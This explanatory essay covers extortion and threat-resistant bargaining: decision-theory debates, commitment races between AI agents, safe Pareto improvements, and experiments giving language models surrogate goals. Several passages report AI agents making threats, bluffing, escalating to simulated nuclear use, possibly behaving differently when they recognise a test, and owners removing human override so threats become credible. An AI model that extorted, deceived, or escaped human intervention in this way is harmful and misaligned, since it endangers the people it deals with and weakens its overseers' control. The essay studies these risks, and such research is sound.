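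The ratio r/t and Bob's critical risk are both 0.1, but they have different uses. Bob uses the critical risk to decide whether to pay someone who has already threatened him, and by then he may be almost certain that she means it. The ratio r/t measures how well a reputation for refusing deters people from threatening him.

Suppose only people who haven't heard about Bob's commitment still threaten him. If all of them would carry out their threats when he refused, the commitment benefits him only if more than nine in ten potential threateners hear about it. If half of them would back down, more than four in five have to hear about it.

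If no threat is made, refusal protects Bob's full 50% share. If he were known to pay, a $1,000 demand would reduce his share to 45%. But he loses everything when refusal fails, so he is risking 50 percentage points to protect five. Refusal is a better bet against a larger demand. Nash's formula gave Alice $4,750, which would leave Bob with about 26%. Refusing that demand is worthwhile if r/t is below 0.475.

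A threatener has a reason to ask for little, because a small demand can look too small to be worth a fight. Bob can answer this by adding up every demand he would face as a payer. If he expects five demands of $200 a year, they cost him as much as one demand for $1,000, and he should compare that total with the yearly chance of ruin.

### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

Suppose Bob has not committed in advance to refusing, and he receives a threat he fully believes. Paying will cost him $1,000 and refusing will cost him $10,000. According to causal decision theory, the most popular account of rational choice among philosophers who work on the subject, he should judge each act by what it would bring about, so he should pay. People who would refuse in his position rarely receive such threats, but refusing now cannot prevent a threat he has already received.

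*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) argues that Bob should refuse to pay a blackmailer. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which other people may also be computing. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if the blackmailer can predict Bob accurately, her model of him reaches the same decision he does. Bob should therefore choose as if he were setting both his own decision and her prediction of it. She would threaten him if his way of deciding led to payment, but probably wouldn't if it led to refusal.

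In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a secret that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. A victim who would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000, while one who would refuse loses $1 million 0.09% of the time, or $900 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the victim should refuse, even after receiving the threat.

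This is the r/t condition again, with t equal to 1 and a threshold of 0.1%. If the blackmailer made the mistake 0.11% of the time, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and functional decision theory would recommend paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this second figure as 0.011%, which must be a slip, since refusal would then cost only $110.)

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, leads to much the same advice. An agent picks the policy with the best average results, given what it knew before it observed anything, and then follows it whatever it sees. With the earlier figures of 40% and 3%, refusing loses less on average, so Bob should refuse Alice even after she has convinced him that she will press the button. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they prefer a version of their theory in which agents choose policies. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend functional decision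 theory in a philosophy journal, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (not the co-author of Schwarz and Sonin's model of brinkmanship) thinks this advice is absurd. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines that you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in a similar situation again. He thinks you should obviously pay, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table", even if you might not have been blackmailed had you been a different sort of person.

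The example works only if the blackmailer is an extraordinarily good predictor. If ruin means losing $10,000 and she threatens everyone who would pay, functional decision theory recommends refusing the $1 demand only if she mistakenly threatens fewer than one in 10,000 of the people who would refuse. If she errs more often, both theories recommend paying. But the theories still disagree about what to do when facing a predictor that is accurate enough.

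Both sides can claim that their agents do better, because they make different comparisons. Of two people who have both received the threat, the one who pays ends up richer, but over a whole lifetime the refuser may end up richer because she receives fewer threats. In the comments under his essay, Schwarz accepts that selfish people who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. He thinks it is fairer to compare how people do across a wide range of decisions, however they came to face them, though he admits he can't prove it.

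Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for functional decision theory only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do and not on how they reason. They accept that any theory loses if somebody sets out to punish its followers. Schwarz replies that nobody has a neutral test for which problems are fair. He also objects that the theory asks people to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, and that we have no good account of what would follow from such an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that how to work out what would follow is an open question.

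Causal decision theorists have their own ways to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a causal agent would pay to bind itself to refusing before a threat arrived, because this would cause the blackmailer to stay away. Schwarz adds that a designer could make an agent resist blackmail by giving it a strong sense of pride. If surrendering to Alice feels worse to Bob than losing another $9,000, he can refuse her without any new theory of choice.

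A person may even be able to commit after the threat is made. In an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man drinks a drug that makes him temporarily irrational and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber can only leave. Before the robber acts, the drug changes how the man will behave, which is the kind of effect a causal decision theorist looks for.

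Both theories recommend that a group able to plan ahead make a binding commitment if one is available and doesn't require giving up too much, so the dispute matters less for such a group than it seems to. The theories disagree about whether someone who never made a commitment should refuse, and his refusal helps him only if the threatener could have predicted it. The threatener can't read his mind, so she has to judge him by his record, his promises and the penalties he would face. A causal decision theorist can also take all of these into account.

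Choosing policies doesn't settle who gives way, either. Alice could adopt the policy of always pressing the button after a refusal, because people pay someone who is known to do this, and her reasoning mirrors Bob's. If both stick to their policies, she loses $500 and he loses $10,000. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni says that several common arguments that smart agents will avoid conflict are unconvincing and overconfident, though he expects such agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

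### Paying some of the time

Bob can make Alice's threat unprofitable by refusing often enough, even if he sometimes pays. The chance that he pays only has to stay below her break-even point, which is what it costs her to carry out the threat divided by the sum of that cost and her demand. If carrying it out costs her $500 and she demands $1,000, the break-even point is one third. Bob could commit to rolling a die and paying only on a one, or to any other method that makes payment less likely than one in three.

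Paying some of the time makes mistakes less expensive. Suppose somebody who hasn't heard of Bob's policy threatens him and is certain to carry out the threat if Bob refuses. Always refusing costs Bob $10,000, while paying just under a third of the time costs him about $7,000 on average. Paying that often is then better than always paying if r/t is below about 0.14, compared with 0.1 for always refusing.

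The chance of payment must fall as the demand rises. If Alice asks for $5,000, Bob can pay at most 9% of the time, and his average loss against someone who doesn't know his policy is still about $9,500. If he were equally likely to pay every demand, she would ask for more.

Yudkowsky proposed a similar rule for the ultimatum game, in which one player suggests how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other says no. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair and the first offers her $4. Under the rule, she accepts slightly less than five times in six. The first player can then expect a little under $5 on average, which is less than he would get by offering an even split. But if he honestly has a different idea of what is fair, they still reach a deal more than 80% of the time.

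The rule works better the more the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. If pressing the button cost Alice $99,000, Bob could pay her $1,000 almost 99% of the time and the threat would still lose her money on average. The 1% group in Christiano's example has much less to lose. It stands to gain 49 points and lose one, so the majority can give in at most 2% of the time.

This policy fails if Alice can back down without losing anything, because she could repeat her demand after each refusal. If Bob has a 30% chance of paying each time, three demands give her a 66% chance of being paid. He therefore has to make one random choice for each threat and stick to the result. If he doesn't know what the threat would cost her, he should use a low estimate. With an estimate of $50, he could pay less than 5% of the time, which is almost the same as always refusing.

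A random policy is also harder for others to check. If people hear that Bob has paid someone, they can't tell whether he followed the die or lost his nerve. He would need to roll it in public, and would still need something to stop him from paying when the roll meant he should refuse.

### Where the policy breaks down

If Alice hates Bob so much that she would ruin him even after he paid, he loses $10,000 under either policy. Refusal leaves him worse off only against people who would spare him if he paid but ruin him if he refused. An Alice who doesn't care whether she presses the button could be one of them, since nothing Bob does to discourage a demand gives her a reason not to press it. If many people are like her, r may be too high for Bob to rely on refusal.

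Bob may also mistake an ordinary claim for extortion. A bank that says it will take his house unless he pays his mortgage sounds like it is extorting him, but it would take the house to recover its money even if this never frightened anyone into paying. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that refusing costs Bob an average of $300 a year and paying costs $400. If there is also a 2% chance each year that he refuses to pay a genuine $1,000 debt and loses $10,000, his net loss from that mistake is $9,000. This adds an average of $180 a year, which raises the cost of refusing to $480 and makes it the worse policy.

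A threatener can exploit the opposite mistake by making her threat look like a natural hazard. Bob should get out of the way of a falling boulder, because boulders don't fall in order to make people move. But if Alice has learned that people give way to boulders, she may start rolling them. She can also send a messenger who has no authority to change her terms. The messenger won't respond to anything Bob says or does, but Alice might. Bob should ask whether someone arranged the danger because they expected him to give in.

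Some losses are too great to treat as part of an average. In Christiano's example, the majority would lose 49 points by giving in and 99 by refusing and being destroyed. Counting only points, it should refuse if r/t is below about 0.49. But most people would think the destruction of everything is far more than twice as bad as losing half. If the majority considers it 100 times as bad, it should refuse only if r/t is below 0.01, and it would not survive testing that estimate if the estimate were wrong.

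Groups have a further problem because one member may give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms, but that only the United States and Britain keep it. The member who would suffer the harm is the most tempted to give in, and doing so weakens the commitment for everyone.

Even a small chance that each person gives in can add up across a group. Suppose Alice can destroy something that every member of a group values, and any member can save it by paying her $1,000. If each has a 5% chance of paying, Alice would lose money by threatening only one member. With eight members, the chance that at least one pays is about 34%, just enough to make the threat profitable. With 20 members, it is about 64%.

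A group can reverse this by requiring several people to approve any payment. If three officers must all agree and each has a 30% chance of giving in, the chance of payment is less than 3%. This assumes they decide independently, which they may not do if a hostage's family is in the next room.

### A division rule that ignores some threats

Bob might instead try to get people to accept a rule for dividing things that gives threats less weight. Diffractor, who criticised threat-based bargaining in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, later proposed such a rule, the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"), on the forum LessWrong.

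The rule starts by imagining that Alice acts first and that Bob then does whatever is best for himself. She can offer him just enough money to do whatever makes their combined total largest instead. The most she can have left after paying him is A. Now suppose that Bob acts first and makes Alice the same kind of offer. The most he can have left is B. If S is the largest total they can have between them, the ROSE value averages the two cases:

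- Alice gets (S + A − B)/2
- Bob gets (S − A + B)/2

These formulas resemble Nash's, but they use what each party could extract by buying the other's cooperation instead of what each would have after a fight.

Alice and Bob have $20,000 between them. If Alice acts first and leaves the button alone, Bob has $10,000 without her help, so she can keep the other $10,000. If she presses it, Bob has nothing, so she can keep everything that is left, but that is only $9,500. She does better to leave it alone, because pressing it lowers the total by more than it lowers the amount she has to match. A and B are therefore both $10,000, and each person keeps what they started with, whereas Nash's formula gave Alice $14,750.

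With more than two parties, the rule averages over every order in which they could act. Diffractor first tried a version based on contests between coalitions, but it could leave a party with less than that party could secure alone. The problem appeared in an example where a bomb will destroy a shared house unless someone puts a dollar into the bomb. Diffractor treats the bomb as a player that would rather explode than go without the dollar, and the coalition version gave this player too little to prevent the explosion.

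In the simplest case, where one party can act and the other can only pay, Diffractor proves that no other rule satisfies five conditions at once. The conditions include giving nobody less than they could secure alone and ignoring weapons that their owners can use for free. Diffractor has no equally convincing proof for the general case. Where people can't transfer money, there may also be several ROSE points, and the parties would then have to bargain over which to use.

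The rule is weakest against threats that depend on what the target does. Suppose Alice can build the kind of machine she needed earlier, one that presses the button unless Bob sends her $1,000. Once it is running, Bob does best by paying and keeping $9,000. A therefore rises to $11,000, and the ROSE value gives Alice $10,500. These figures, like those for the plain button, are new calculations from Diffractor's formulas.

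Under the ROSE value, Alice would gain the same $500 if the machine destroyed only $2,000 of Bob's money, so she has no reason to build a more destructive weapon than she needs to enforce her demand. Under Nash's formula, she would gain $750 with the weaker machine and $4,750 with the stronger one. But the ROSE value gives her a reason to demand more. If the machine presses the button unless Bob sends her $9,999, she ends up with about $15,000, slightly more than Nash's formula gives her.

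Agreeing on this rule would not protect Bob from such a machine. He would have to convince Alice, before she built it, that he would never send the money.

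## AI agents that can prove their commitments

Bob has to prove that he will refuse, and Alice has to prove that her machine will stop only if he pays. People find such things hard to prove, because they can't read each other's minds and can usually go back on a promise. This might be easier for software agents that negotiate on people's behalf. An agent's owner could show its code to the other side, let them run a copy, and then lock the code against changes.

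*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems deal with each other, points out that the ability to make commitments also enables extortion. It adds that a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene. Suppose Alice's agent will certainly press the button if Bob refuses to pay, but Alice can stop it at the last moment and would do so 95% of the time. The chance that the threat is carried out is then only 5%, below Bob's critical risk of 10%, so he should refuse. If Alice gives up her power to stop the agent, he should pay. She therefore has a reason to remove a safeguard that could prevent a disaster if the agent failed to register his payment.

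Similarly, if Bob can overrule his agent, Alice can ignore the agent's refusals and frighten Bob instead. Hammond and colleagues list possible remedies such as keeping humans in the loop and limiting agents' power to commit, but both would weaken Bob's refusal as well as Alice's threat.

### What is possible today

Anyone who has an agent's software can copy it, and its owner can retrain it or change its instructions. Some blockchain contracts already hold money and release it automatically, and neither party can cancel them. Some processors can certify which program they are running.

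Proving what a language model will do is much harder. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that people can't simply read, and companies keep these numbers secret for most leading models. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, couldn't even see how likely most of these models were to give each answer, so they had to estimate it by asking the same question 20 times.

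Alice can still learn something by testing a copy of Bob's agent repeatedly. If it refuses her demand 20 times out of 20, she can be fairly confident that it would pay less than 14% of the time. She needs a one in three chance of payment to profit from a $1,000 demand, so she should leave Bob alone. But she also has to know that Bob will send the same agent to the real negotiation, that he can't overrule it, and that it doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

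*A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists abilities that AIs "might develop", including tools for verifying commitments by inspecting the inside of a neural network. Much of the theory below assumes that agents already have similar tools.

Being easy to inspect can hurt the target. If Bob's agent sometimes pays, Alice can try thousands of demands on a copy of it and find the largest one it accepts. She could then take nearly everything the agent is willing to pay, as a ransomware gang could if it knew how much each victim would pay.

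### Commitment races

If Alice locks in a demand before Bob does, he has to accept it or fight, so each wants to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this could lead to disaster. He considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such agents bully anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to anyone who makes a credible threat. The outcome depends on who learns about the other's commitment before making their own, which may not match the order in which they commit.

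In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk (a group that studies conflict between AI systems), DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in 60% before either finds out.

Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource worth 100. If neither locks in a demand, they get 50 each. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both do, they fight and get nothing. An AI gains by locking in a demand if the chance that the other has also done so is below 20%. If each locks in a demand 20% of the time, neither can do better by changing its behaviour. They then fight 4% of the time and get 48 each on average, which is 2 less than they would each get if neither could commit.

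An AI could promise to drop its demand if it discovers that the other side has committed to an incompatible one. DiGiovanni objects that the other side might exploit this promise by demanding more, so both sides may still prefer to commit unconditionally.

Even agents that only want to resist bullies could end up at war. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have bound themselves to punish bullying but define it differently. One defines it as demanding more than Nash's bargaining rule allows, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob dividing 100 acres, Nash's rule would give Alice about 76 acres and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule about 74. If Alice's agent insists on 76 and Bob's will concede only 74, they go to war over two or three acres.

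Kokotajlo argues that even a clever AI might not avoid this, because agents do better as a group if they all think for longer, but each gains by committing before it has thought very much. He also expects AIs to make lasting commitments more easily than people do, since they can alter their own code, and thinks some AIs may be harder to retaliate against. But he isn't certain that the problem is serious, and he doesn't claim that such disasters are the default outcome.

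Racing to commit first is worthwhile only if the other side is likely to give way. If an agent follows Yudkowsky's rule for the ultimatum game, its opponent gains nothing by locking in a demand for 60. But an opponent that didn't know the agent follows this rule may already have locked in that demand, and the two will then fight about one time in six.

### Refusal as a move in the race

Bob's commitment to refuse extortion is also an attempt to move first. It is safer than locking in a demand for 60%, because two parties who refuse extortion and define it the same way have no reason to fight. The commitment harms Bob only if Alice has locked in a threat.

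The danger depends on how quickly news of a commitment travels. Suppose Alice and Bob each pick a random moment in a 100-day period, Alice to lock in her threat and Bob to lock in his refusal. News of either commitment takes five days to arrive. Alice gives up her plan if she hears about Bob's refusal before she locks in her threat, and Bob pays the $1,000 if he hears about her threat before he locks in his refusal. About 10% of the time, neither hears in time and Bob loses all $10,000. His average loss is about $1,430, so he would do better to pay every time. Trying to commit first saves him money only if news arrives within about 2.7 days.

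Bob can avoid most of this risk by committing on the first day. He may well be able to move faster than Alice, who has to find a weapon and a target. But the less time he takes, the more likely he is to choose a bad definition of extortion. If that definition wrongly includes his mortgage, for example, the locked agent will keep treating the mortgage as extortion.

Alice could also avoid finding out what Bob has done. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an agent can close the channel through which it would learn about the other side's commitments, to show that those commitments can't influence it. This is risky because the other side might do the same. The model leaves open whether agents can force each other to verify anything. If they can't, Bob's refusal may not deter Alice even if he can prove it perfectly.

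### Making failed bargains less destructive

As DiGiovanni explains, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as they would have been without the change, whatever strategies they would have used. The parties therefore don't have to agree on what would be fair.

DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give a formal definition. Let p stand for the programs the parties would originally have used, f(p) for the changed programs, and Uᵢ for party i's payoff. The change f is a safe Pareto improvement if

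Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for every party i and every possible p, and if at least one party does strictly better for some p.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents dispute land worth 100. In a war, Alice would have a 60% chance of winning all of it, but the fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. On average, she would get 48 and Bob would get 32. Their agents could instead make the same demands but agree that, if talks fail, they will simulate the war and accept the result. Alice would then get 60 on average and Bob would get 40.

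They may still not agree to this. Alice might fear that Bob will bargain harder once war does no damage, and each might insist on a different simulation. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each agent has its own reasons to accept an arrangement that avoids the worst outcomes.

In an approach called renegotiation, each agent submits a program that can read the other's program. If the other side hasn't submitted a renegotiation program, the agent bargains as it would have without renegotiation. Otherwise, it makes the same demands, but if bargaining fails, it proposes less harmful outcomes and accepts one that the other side has also proposed. DiGiovanni's agenda gives the example of two AIs bargaining over a successor's values. One demands 50% of the influence over those values. The other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation,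 they still fail to agree and fight for control, but neither sets off the device.

The 2024 result guarantees that no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely. If $1,000 is the most Alice can demand, complete concession would leave Bob with $9,000. Suppose he refuses and she has bound herself to press the button. Their programs could instead commit Bob to burning $1,000 of his own money and Alice to leaving the button alone. Bob loses as much as if he had paid, so refusing gains him nothing, but he avoids ruin. If Alice could demand $9,999, the result would guarantee him only $1.

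The guarantee protects Alice too. For her, complete concession means dropping her demand, so she ends up with at least $10,000. If Bob refuses to give in, she now loses nothing, whereas pressing the button would have cost her $500. If she knows in advance that he will use such a program, she has less reason to refrain from threatening him.

The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agents choose their programs independently. According to *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, it also assumes that they maximise expected utility, have fixed abilities, can credibly commit to complicated conditional behaviour, and make their full commitments all at once. They must also verify how each other's programs would have responded to other commitments, and believe that the other side won't punish them for offering a fallback.

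DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the main argument may not need simultaneous commitments, but this still needs checking. One published algorithm also needs fixing because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites the other side to exploit it.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that Bob gives his agent so that Alice will threaten something Bob doesn't care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann coined the term a year later. His post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares the extra goal to a "honeypot".

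Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case in which Alice wants Bob's business to leave the local market. By default, she threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking it. The surrogate goal changes what happens as follows:

1. Before any threat arrives, Bob makes his agent treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as being just as bad as Alice spending $100 on the advertisements.
2. He proves this to Alice.
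3. Alice threatens to burn $100 unless the business leaves the market.
4. The agent gives in exactly as often as it would have given in to the threat of advertisements.
5. If it gives in, Alice gets what she wanted. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers no harm.

The same method would work for the button. Pressing it costs Alice $500, so Bob's agent would treat her burning $500 as being as bad as Bob losing $10,000. Suppose the agent pays her $1,000 demand 60% of the time, and she always carries out her threat when it refuses:

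| Average result | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to burn $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's payments to Alice | $600 | $600 |
| Alice's gain after costs | $400 | $400 |
| Bob's loss from executed threats | $4,000 | $0 |
| Total destroyed | $4,200 | $200 |

The surrogate goal prevents most of the destruction, but Bob's share of influence still falls from 50% to 45% whenever his agent gives in to a threat. If the agent would always have given in, the surrogate goal doesn't help Bob.

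Alice also needs a reason to switch to the harmless threat, since both threats earn her the same amount. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against his real interests. But if Alice hasn't heard of the surrogate goal or doesn't understand it, she may press the button anyway, and the agent's resistance would have made ruin more likely. Bob could instead let her make the harmless threat a little more cheaply, for example by burning $490.

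*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) explains that Bob's bargaining position suffers if burning money costs Alice too little. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann describes private information as a key obstacle, because the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other. Suppose Bob doesn't know whether pressing the button costs Alice $300 or $500. If he makes the harmless threat cost her $500, she will still prefer to press the button if it costs $300. Setting the harmless threat at $300 covers both cases, but if the button really costs $500, Nash's formula raises his payment from $4,750 to $4,850. The extra $100 may be worth paying to avoid ruin.

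### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a dishonest company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about him if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost.

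The models could only give in or refuse. The researchers wanted them to give in to the money-burning threat as often as the unmodified models gave in to the ordinary one. They first had to adjust the models' starting behaviour, because some never gave in to threats and others gave in even to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The results therefore show how well a model can carry its response over from one threat to another, not how models respond without such adjustments.

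The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 by training it further on 69 example scenarios, then tested it on the other 32.

One method used three separate prompts. The first had the model decide whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, such as a threat to burn money. If it did, the second had the model translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat. The third prompt, which didn't mention surrogate goals, had the model respond to the translation. Keeping the steps separate matters because the model may be less likely to give in if the prompt shows that the threat is only to burn money, which won't hurt anyone.

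The researchers also checked 1,216 situations in which someone might burn money for reasons other than extortion. A model that gave its surrogate goal too much weight might, for example, waste its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes.

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change in behaviour when nobody is making a threat |
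|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the other two | Just over 5% with written reasoning, more than 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues measured the match by squaring the difference between the two probabilities of giving in, so an average score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points. They also checked that the models still responded normally to ordinary threats. On this test, the errors of fine-tuning and the three-step method were so small that the estimates were negative after a correction for random variation. The simple prompt did badly on this test too.

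Even a small difference in how Bob's agent responds to the two threats could change which one Alice makes. Suppose the agent pays 60% of the time when she threatens to press the button but only 57% of the time when she threatens to burn money. Her average gain from the harmless threat falls from $400 to $355, so she threatens to press the button instead. To get her to choose the harmless threat, Bob would have to let her threaten to burn about $395 instead of $500.

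Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt noticeably lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores but not GPT-4's, apparently because Claude refused to answer more often. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats in the three-step method that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

These models were old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The researchers had fine-tuned a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 two years earlier. Newer models may follow the simple prompt more reliably, but they may also be quicker to identify burning money as harmless. The three-step method's advantage is less likely to depend on the model's age, because if the detection and translation are correct, the model responds to an ordinary threat.

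The experiment tested only the target's side of the bargain, so no second agent had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. The harmless threats also had obvious ordinary equivalents, which they may lack outside the experiment. For example, if Bob could answer hostile advertisements with his own campaign, it isn't clear what his agent should do when Alice threatens to burn money instead.

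### Objections and replies

If failed threats no longer hurt Bob, he has a reason to make his agent tougher, and Alice may then go back to threatening his real interests. The same problem affects other safe Pareto improvements. In the race between two AIs, suppose a fallback leaves each with 30 after a clash instead of nothing. If they still lock in a demand 20% of the time, their average result rises from 48 to 49.2. But the fallback also makes locking in the better choice for each AI unless the other does so more than half the time. If both adjust, they clash 25% of the time and average 45 each, less than the 48 they averaged without the fallback.

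DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might prevent this. Participation independence means an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence means it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. Suppose an AI locks in a demand half the time against everyone because it expects most opponents to offer the fallback. It meets the first condition but not the second. It is unclear which condition agents would insist on.

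Oesterheld's reply, which DiGiovanni cites, is to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining decisions. If Bob's agent then makes those decisions itself, it has no reason to be bolder than before, because it treats burned money as a real loss. But Bob may still make decisions of his own. Oesterheld accepts that it would be a problem if people trained their AIs differently for years beforehand because they expected surrogate goals to protect them.

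Oesterheld also points out a gap in the argument for surrogate goals. They may leave Bob better off than his agent's default behaviour would, but that doesn't show he should prefer them to every alternative, such as never paying. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by looking for changes that improve any program, so an agent could add them to whatever policy it prefers.

A surrogate goal also doesn't protect Bob from someone who wants to hurt him, because a spiteful Alice would rather press the button than burn her own money.

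DiGiovanni expects capable AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty decisions could rule out these improvements. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against losing control of the AI, but it would also stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal when nobody was available to approve it.

Bob could combine a surrogate goal with a commitment to refuse. In an earlier example, paying cost him an average of $400 a year, while refusing cost $600 because he had a 6% chance of meeting someone who would ruin him anyway. If two thirds of those people burned money instead, the chance of ruin would fall to 2% and refusing would cost him $200. But people who threaten Bob because they haven't heard that he's committed to refusing probably won't have heard of his surrogate goal either.

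## How language models respond to threats and make them

An AI agent that bargains for Bob will refuse extortion only if someone makes it refuse. Language models have no standard response to threats, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to adjust their models before testing surrogate goals. Other researchers have observed models receiving and making threats, though no experiment described here closely resembles Alice's dealings with Bob.

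### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the crisis and predicted the other's next move. Each then chose a signal, which could include a conditional threat, and an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models moved at the same time, and each then learned what the other had done.

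Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and held steady or escalated after the rest. Opponents de-escalated even less often after nuclear weapons were used, at 18% according to the paper's main text or 14% (4 of 28) according to an appendix. Eight of the 30 available actions involved conceding something, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

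The 73% figure doesn't establish Payne's conclusion that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, because it combines opponents that escalated with opponents that held steady, some of which may have been complying. In one game, GPT-5.2 threatened to respond if its opponent made further advances. An opponent that stopped advancing but kept its forces where they were would have met that demand, but the threat would still count as a failure. For the same reason, the 27% isn't comparable with the 41.4% success rate that Sechser found for threats between states.

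It's also unclear whether the threats made any difference, because Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after turns without a threat. Threats may have helped a little if that rate was 20%, or made matters worse if it was 35%.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and Claude made 34. GPT-5.2 played longer games, but it also made threats more often, on roughly 86% of its turns compared with 18% of Claude's. Some of this gap may come from phrasing, since Payne counted only threats with an explicit "if".

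GPT-5.2 seldom acted on its threats, while Claude's actions matched its warnings more closely. Claude's threats worked 29% of the time and GPT-5.2's 27%, a much smaller gap than would be expected if a record of following through made threats more effective. But Claude's 34 threats are too few to rule out a large difference. Even if each were an independent trial, Claude's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 46%, and threats made in the same game aren't independent.

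### Why no model conceded

The rules of the simulation gave the models little reason to concede. After each turn, territory moved automatically towards whichever side had acted more aggressively, and a bigger gap in aggression moved more of it. A model therefore lost territory whenever it acted less aggressively than its opponent, whether or not it agreed to anything. This is closer to robbery than to extortion, where Bob keeps his money if he refuses and Alice backs down.

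Conceding would have widened the gap and lost more territory. The two sides also could not end the game by agreeing on terms. A model could surrender completely, but a smaller concession did not commit the other side to stopping.

The instructions also stressed the consequences of backing down. In one scenario, allies would defect from a leader who appeared weak, and in another, defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. A model might reasonably treat such a briefing as an instruction to stand firm. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected how the models behaved.

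The missing concessions are therefore weak evidence of what the same models would do for a shop owner who had to choose between paying $1,000 and losing $10,000.

### The model that held back

GPT-5.2 often showed restraint in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against the other models. In one, it announced that it "will not accept a coerced territorial outcome". Claude, which had already used a tactical nuclear weapon, dismissed the announcement as hollow and won.

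GPT-5.2 acted very differently in its eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them and won six. Payne suggests that its safety training discourages escalation but loses its effect when defeat looks certain. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, however, including one in which the enemy seemed about to launch a nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

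These results are weak evidence for the worry that a restrained group will lose its share to others. The rules rewarded aggression, so a player that held back was bound to lose ground. GPT-5.2 also wasn't fully restrained. It kept making threats it didn't carry out, and its opponents learned to treat it as a bluffer. A group that never made threats wouldn't get that reputation, although others might still exploit it.

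A model that showed restraint lost much less when its opponent did too. GPT-5.2 played one game against itself, and in 40 turns neither copy went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The game ended with a territorial balance of 0.48 points, short of the 5 that either side needed to win outright.

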